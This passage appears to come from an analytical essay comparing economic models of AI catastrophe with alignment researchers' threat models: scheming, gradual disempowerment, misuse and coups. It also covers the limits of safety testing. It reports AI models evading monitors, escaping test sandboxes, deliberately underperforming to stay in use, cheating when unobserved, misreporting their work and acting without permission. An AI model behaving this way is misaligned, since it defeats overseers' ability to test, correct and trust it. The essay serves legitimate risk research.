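The results depend heavily on whether permanent AI control counts as a catastrophe when people survive. To get 10 percent growth, Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept only a 4.9 percent chance of extinction, but a 40 percent chance of an AI that kept everyone alive at today's consumption forever. If the AI ruled permanently but made everyone rich, Jones's model would count no loss, because utility depends only on consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead treat permanent loss of control as no better than death. Neither model measures how much people value governing themselves.

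*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) represents the second outcome more directly. In one scenario, AI takes all the gains from faster growth, while a fairly stagnant human economy continues beside it. Measured total output would boom, and measured inequality among people might even fall, while people lost almost all their share of the economy.

Economists have modeled the third outcome less. In race models, a team or state may lose a great deal when a rival builds a safe AI first, but the models leave out the winning country's citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a government that depends on AI taxes would have less reason to serve its citizens, as can happen in states that depend on oil revenue. The comparison suggests a loss of power more clearly than a loss of income, since some oil states spend heavily on citizens who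 have little say in government.

A model that includes only extinction can also give the wrong value for a safety measure. Suppose a way of making AI obey its owner cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 percent but raises the chance of permanent rule by a few people from 5 to 15 percent. Jones's planner would take only the first change into account. If people considered permanent rule by a few at least half as bad as extinction, the measure would leave them no better off.

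## How the models compare with alignment researchers' accounts of the danger

Economists mostly start from a probability of catastrophe and ask what to do about it. Alignment researchers ask how AI could come to harm people, and usually answer with a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of these accounts involve an AI that hides its aims and seeks power, a gradual loss of human influence, misuse by people, or a small group that seizes power.

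### Four accounts of the danger

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power. Like Growiec and Prettner, he argued that almost any goal gives such a system a reason to seek control. Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

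- By 2070, people can build such systems at a reasonable cost (65 percent).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
- Building systems that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
- This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
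- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 percent. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he gave a roughly 25 percent chance that a capable, goal-directed system would behave well in training merely to gain power later.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann explained in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* how ordinary training could lead to this. Training rewards whatever earns a high score, including tricks that only look like success, and the resulting habits may carry over to situations where nobody is scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports a similar case on a small scale. Some training exercises accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and the model then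 used related tricks in exercises it had not trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI plotting against people or deceiving them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a company that no longer needs workers might lobby a government that no longer needs workers' taxes. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

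Misuse needs only a capable AI and somebody who wants to do harm. Anthropic tests its models against two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower level.

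In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI that obeys the wrong people. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI systems doing those jobs might not refuse, and a developer could train them to be secretly loyal to one person. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an international version of this danger, in which the first state to build superintelligence dominates the others. They add that if the AI escaped control, it "might itself become the hierarch".

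### Comparing the accounts

The table compares these threat models with the economic models.

| Account | What happens | Does the danger show in time? | What makes people safer? | Does the decision-maker keep control? | Are the risks independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden power-seeking | AI systems take control | Perhaps not, if they behave well in tests | Research, and time to do it | Not after a takeover | No, one flaw in training can affect many systems |
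| Gradual loss of influence | No single event | Yes, but it becomes harder to reverse | Institutions that still answer to people | Less and less | No, each loss makes others more likely |
| Misuse | People use AI to attack others | Often, through tests and smaller attacks | Safeguards, and defences such as vaccines | Yes, unless anyone can download the AI | Mostly |
| Seizure of power | A few people command obedient AI | Perhaps not, if they plan in secret | Limits on who can command AI | Yes, but the decision-maker may be the danger | Partly |
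| Most economic models | Extinction at adoption or on a random date | No, except in models of learning | Money or time, through an assumed formula | Yes | Yes, given the hazard rate |

Misuse fits a hazard rate best, because the hazard follows from quantities that researchers can at least try to estimate. If 1,000 people could carry out a catastrophic attack, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the hazard would be 1 percent a year. If AI raised the number of such people to 100,000 and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

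Of the dangers alignment researchers describe, a gradual loss of human influence fits worst in a model that treats catastrophe as a single event, because there may be no date on which the catastrophe happens. If people lost 5 percent of their remaining influence every year, they would have 60 percent of their original influence after ten years and 8 percent after fifty, without any single disaster that would register in the model.

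The accounts also differ on what safety money should buy. In Jones's spending model, extra money for safety never raises the risk. But safety work that makes AI more obedient could help a small group seize power, and work that makes AI more reliable might lead companies to replace people sooner, which would speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A total for safety spending is therefore of little use until someone decides which danger the money should reduce.

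The social planner in a model chooses on everyone's behalf, but if the danger is a coup, the people who actually have the most power over AI may be the ones planning it. Giving them more authority to manage the risk could increase it.

### Whether the danger would show in time

Testing helps only if dangerous systems fail the tests. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence assumes that they fail with a probability equal to their current risk. Developers' tests in 2026 caught many kinds of bad behaviour, but they provide much less evidence about a system that is trying to pass.

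In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had or had not done, and more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

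OpenAI's cancelled release shows that tests can reveal some dishonest and unauthorised behaviour before launch. It also shows that a company in a competitive market will sometimes give up a product because of such behaviour, which is evidence against the view that competition always prevents restraint. But the cancellation does not show how many flaws the tests missed, and it did not stop development, since OpenAI planned to focus on making future, more capable models safer. In Gan's terms, cancelling a release can reduce the state risk from using a model, but the company has already taken the step risk of training it.

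Anthropic's experience is more mixed. Its monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs checked. In these cases the model was trying to finish a user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of long-term strategic deception. But several recent incidents were caught by outside evaluators, not by the company's own alignment tests. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness to read files outside its test environment, then discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

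In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the next model, released in November. He disagreed with the company's judgment on another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an independent testing organisation, that AI research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. If the estimate is right, people will have less time to respond to any warning.

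AI models can also become more dangerous even as they behave better. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that this model is its best-aligned and probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has made. If a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, expected harm rises by 50 percent.

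Tests of concealment give some idea of how much a model could hide. When Anthropic instructed models to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 percent of attempts when it answered without first reasoning in text, and in 13.9 percent when it reasoned first. An earlier model had reached 15 percent against a weaker monitor. These tests measure how well a model can conceal a task when told to, not whether it would choose to deceive anyone.

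AI models also increasingly recognise tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI. Muse Spark identified scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots" (traps that tempt a model to misbehave) and named Apollo in its reasoning. It also took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay in use.

Some models recognise a test without writing this down, so Anthropic uses tools that read their internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a specific choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. A model that recognised every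 test but behaved the same way outside tests would pose no problem for testers.

A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut this to 7 percent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated its cheating on the original task nearly fivefold.

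The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model may also have read the extra line as a hint that its user disapproved of shortcuts. Across all the tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated only about a third as often as the next most honest model. Still, failing a test is strong evidence of a problem, even though passing means less as models get better at recognising tests. None of these results shows a long-term plan to seize power, but a model with such a plan would try to produce the same results.

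Testing is more reliable for misuse, because testers mainly need to know what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes results from a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model was 8.4 days. But they rated no proposal above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Developers can track such measures from one model to the next, unless a model deliberately underperforms.

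### One hidden fact or many separate risks

Whether tests work matters more under some assumptions about risk than others. If each year carries an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. But the 10 percent might instead describe uncertainty about one hidden fact, such as whether the usual training methods produce AI that will turn against people. If they do, catastrophe happens in the first year, and otherwise there is no danger. The total risk is then 10 percent, however long people use the AI.

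The table includes a mixed case, in which the AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous AI has a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe each year. The risk in the first year is 10 percent in every row. The last column is for the case in which a test before use detects 80 percent of dangerous systems and people never use a system that fails the test.

| Source of the risk | Catastrophe within ten years | If people stop after five years | If people test first and then use the AI for ten years |
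|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent risk every year | 65% | 41% | 65% |
| A hidden flaw that may cause catastrophe in any year | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| A hidden flaw that causes catastrophe in the first year | 10% | 10% | 2% |

Stopping early helps most when the risks are independent, as in the first row. Testing achieves nothing in that case, because every system is equally dangerous and only chance determines whether a catastrophe happens in a given year. Testing is most useful when there is a hidden flaw to find.

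The difference also affects the value of waiting. In Jones's model with γ = 2, postponing faster growth by a year is about as bad as a 0.2 percent chance of extinction. Suppose researchers could use that year to improve the test so that it caught 90 percent of dangerous systems instead of 80. In the last row, the risk would fall from 2 to 1 percent, about five times the reduction needed to justify the delay. In the first row, the year would be wasted unless research also lowered the yearly hazard.

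Survival is also more valuable if the risk comes from a hidden fact about AI. In Thorstad's simplest model, removing a 20 percent risk this century is worth only one century of human existence if every later century is equally dangerous. If the 20 percent risk comes from one fact about AI, and later centuries each carry a risk of only 0.1 percent, removing it is worth 200 centuries.

Real AI development probably falls between these cases, because companies keep releasing new models trained in similar ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but that safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had. Suppose, for illustration, that these phrases mean a 2 percent chance of unnoticed misalignment of this kind and a 60 percent chance that safeguards would prevent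 a catastrophe. The risk from one model would then be 0.8 percent. Ten models would carry a total risk of 7.7 percent if their risks were independent, but only 0.8 percent if either all or none had the flaw, and the safeguards worked for either all or none.

Anthropic argues in part that earlier models give evidence about later ones, which requires some similarity between them. The company also warns that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The more likely such a change is, the less reassurance earlier models' good record provides.

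One laboratory's restraint would reduce the risk less if the laboratories shared similar flaws. If three laboratories each run an independent 10 percent risk, the total risk is 27 percent, and it falls to 19 percent if one drops out. If the same hidden flaw affects all three, the risk is 10 percent whether or not one drops out, though the one that drops out could still warn the others if it discovers the flaw. Gan adds the laboratories' hazards together, so his results leave out this benefit of sharing safety findings.

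Several tests may also fail for the same reason. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and each test misses half of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, a system that passes ten tests has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous system recognises either all the tests or none of them, the chance after ten passes is 11 percent, the same as after one.

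Estimating the steps of an argument separately and multiplying them can instead understate the chance of catastrophe, because the steps may be correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of two steps is 90 percent likely if it is hard and 10 percent likely if it is easy. Each step is then 50 percent likely overall, and multiplying them gives a 25 percent chance of both. But the chance of both is 81 percent if AI is hard to control and 1 percent if it is easy, which averages to 41 percent. Carlsmith allows for this correlation by estimating how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

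Economic theory can model all of this. Acemoglu and Lensman already combine uncertainty about a hidden fact with a hazard rate, and economists could respond to alignment researchers' concerns by doing the same for extinction.

### Whether the argument needs a formal model

In May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that after about 20 years of debate about AI and existential risk, "there isn't a single model done". He invited those who expected catastrophe to show their models and assumptions for others to examine. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, someone opened a prediction market on whether he would accept that such a model existed by October.

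Cowen's complaint was too sweeping. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published a mathematical model of an AI race ten years earlier. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, had reprinted the abstract of Aschenbrenner's modelling paper in 2019. Others had modelled when transformative AI might arrive and how quickly it might improve. But his challenge still had merit, because the models of timing and improvement did not derive a catastrophe, and the others assumed that AI or new technology could be dangerous.

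One person replied that the kind of model Cowen wanted might be impossible. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* gives the example of chimpanzees and ground sloths ten million years ago. An observer who suspected that the chimpanzees' descendants would one day threaten the sloths' would have had no trend to extrapolate. The two groups lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee, so the observer would have needed a story about inventions such as weapons.

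The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a fitted model as evidence of safety. But people still need to state their assumptions clearly, since someone could tell an equally vivid story about a threat that never came. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* offered a model instead, arguing that people worried about AI had mostly ignored Cowen's request for one.

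Economists defend their simple hazard functions on practical grounds. Lashkari praised Jones's spending paper for its simple, transparent analysis and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. A planner choosing between faster growth and survival may need to know only how large the risk is and how it responds to policy, just as insurers can price fire insurance without modelling how a fire spreads.

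Insurers can learn from past fires, but no comparable data exist for AI catastrophe, so a requirement to fit such data would rule out every model, including Jones's. The threat models differ most in how the danger responds to policy. Two dangers with the same 10 percent probability can call for opposite policies if better tests would remove one and have no effect on the other.

Formal models are most useful for checking whether conclusions follow from assumptions. Jones's equations made it possible to find that his baseline counts only a tenth of the cost of ten years' safety spending, a mistake that a verbal argument for heavy spending could have hidden. But algebra would not have shown that a training exercise was teaching Claude to guess passwords, which researchers learned by examining the system.

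Economists and alignment researchers could combine their work in smaller models of things people can observe. Cowen's demand for data is reasonable there, since researchers can measure what fraction of planted flaws a test misses, or how much an AI's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. An economic model could then use those measurements instead of an assumed rate of learning. They would still be far from enough to estimate the chance of extinction, because they could miss rare events and deliberate concealment.

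### Where economists and alignment researchers agree

Like alignment researchers, and unlike many other economists, Jones, Gan and the others discussed here assume that AI could become far more capable than it is now, and they ask what would follow if it did. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, found that forecasts of AI's effect on economic output differ mainly because AI researchers expect AI as capable as people and most economists do not. The low forecasts consider only what recent models can do.

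Economists and alignment researchers both expect competition to weaken safety. In the race models, this follows from the rewards for finishing first. Rendall and colleagues expect it too, but they also warn of a danger, familiar from past arms races, that the race models leave out. AI is harder to count than missiles, so rivals may misjudge each other's strength or fear that they are about to fall behind. Either could start a war even if nobody lost control of an AI. They also argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could start a race.

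O'Neill and colleagues blame the danger on a wider economic system that rewards profit, speed and growth, and they propose replacing growth as its main goal. The racing results don't imply that this remedy is necessary. In Gan's model, a common rule for companies greatly reduces the danger while they still seek profits. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth is even a source of safety.

There is also broad agreement that safety research receives too little money. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety work, a far lower share, though budgets and computing power are not directly comparable.

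The evidence from tests suggests that independent testing is one place to start. Outside evaluators found problems that Anthropic's own tests had missed, yet METR had only ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release to test how well it could do AI research. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, spending another $100 million a year on independent testing would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 34 million. The money would do little good if companies refused access or ignored the results.
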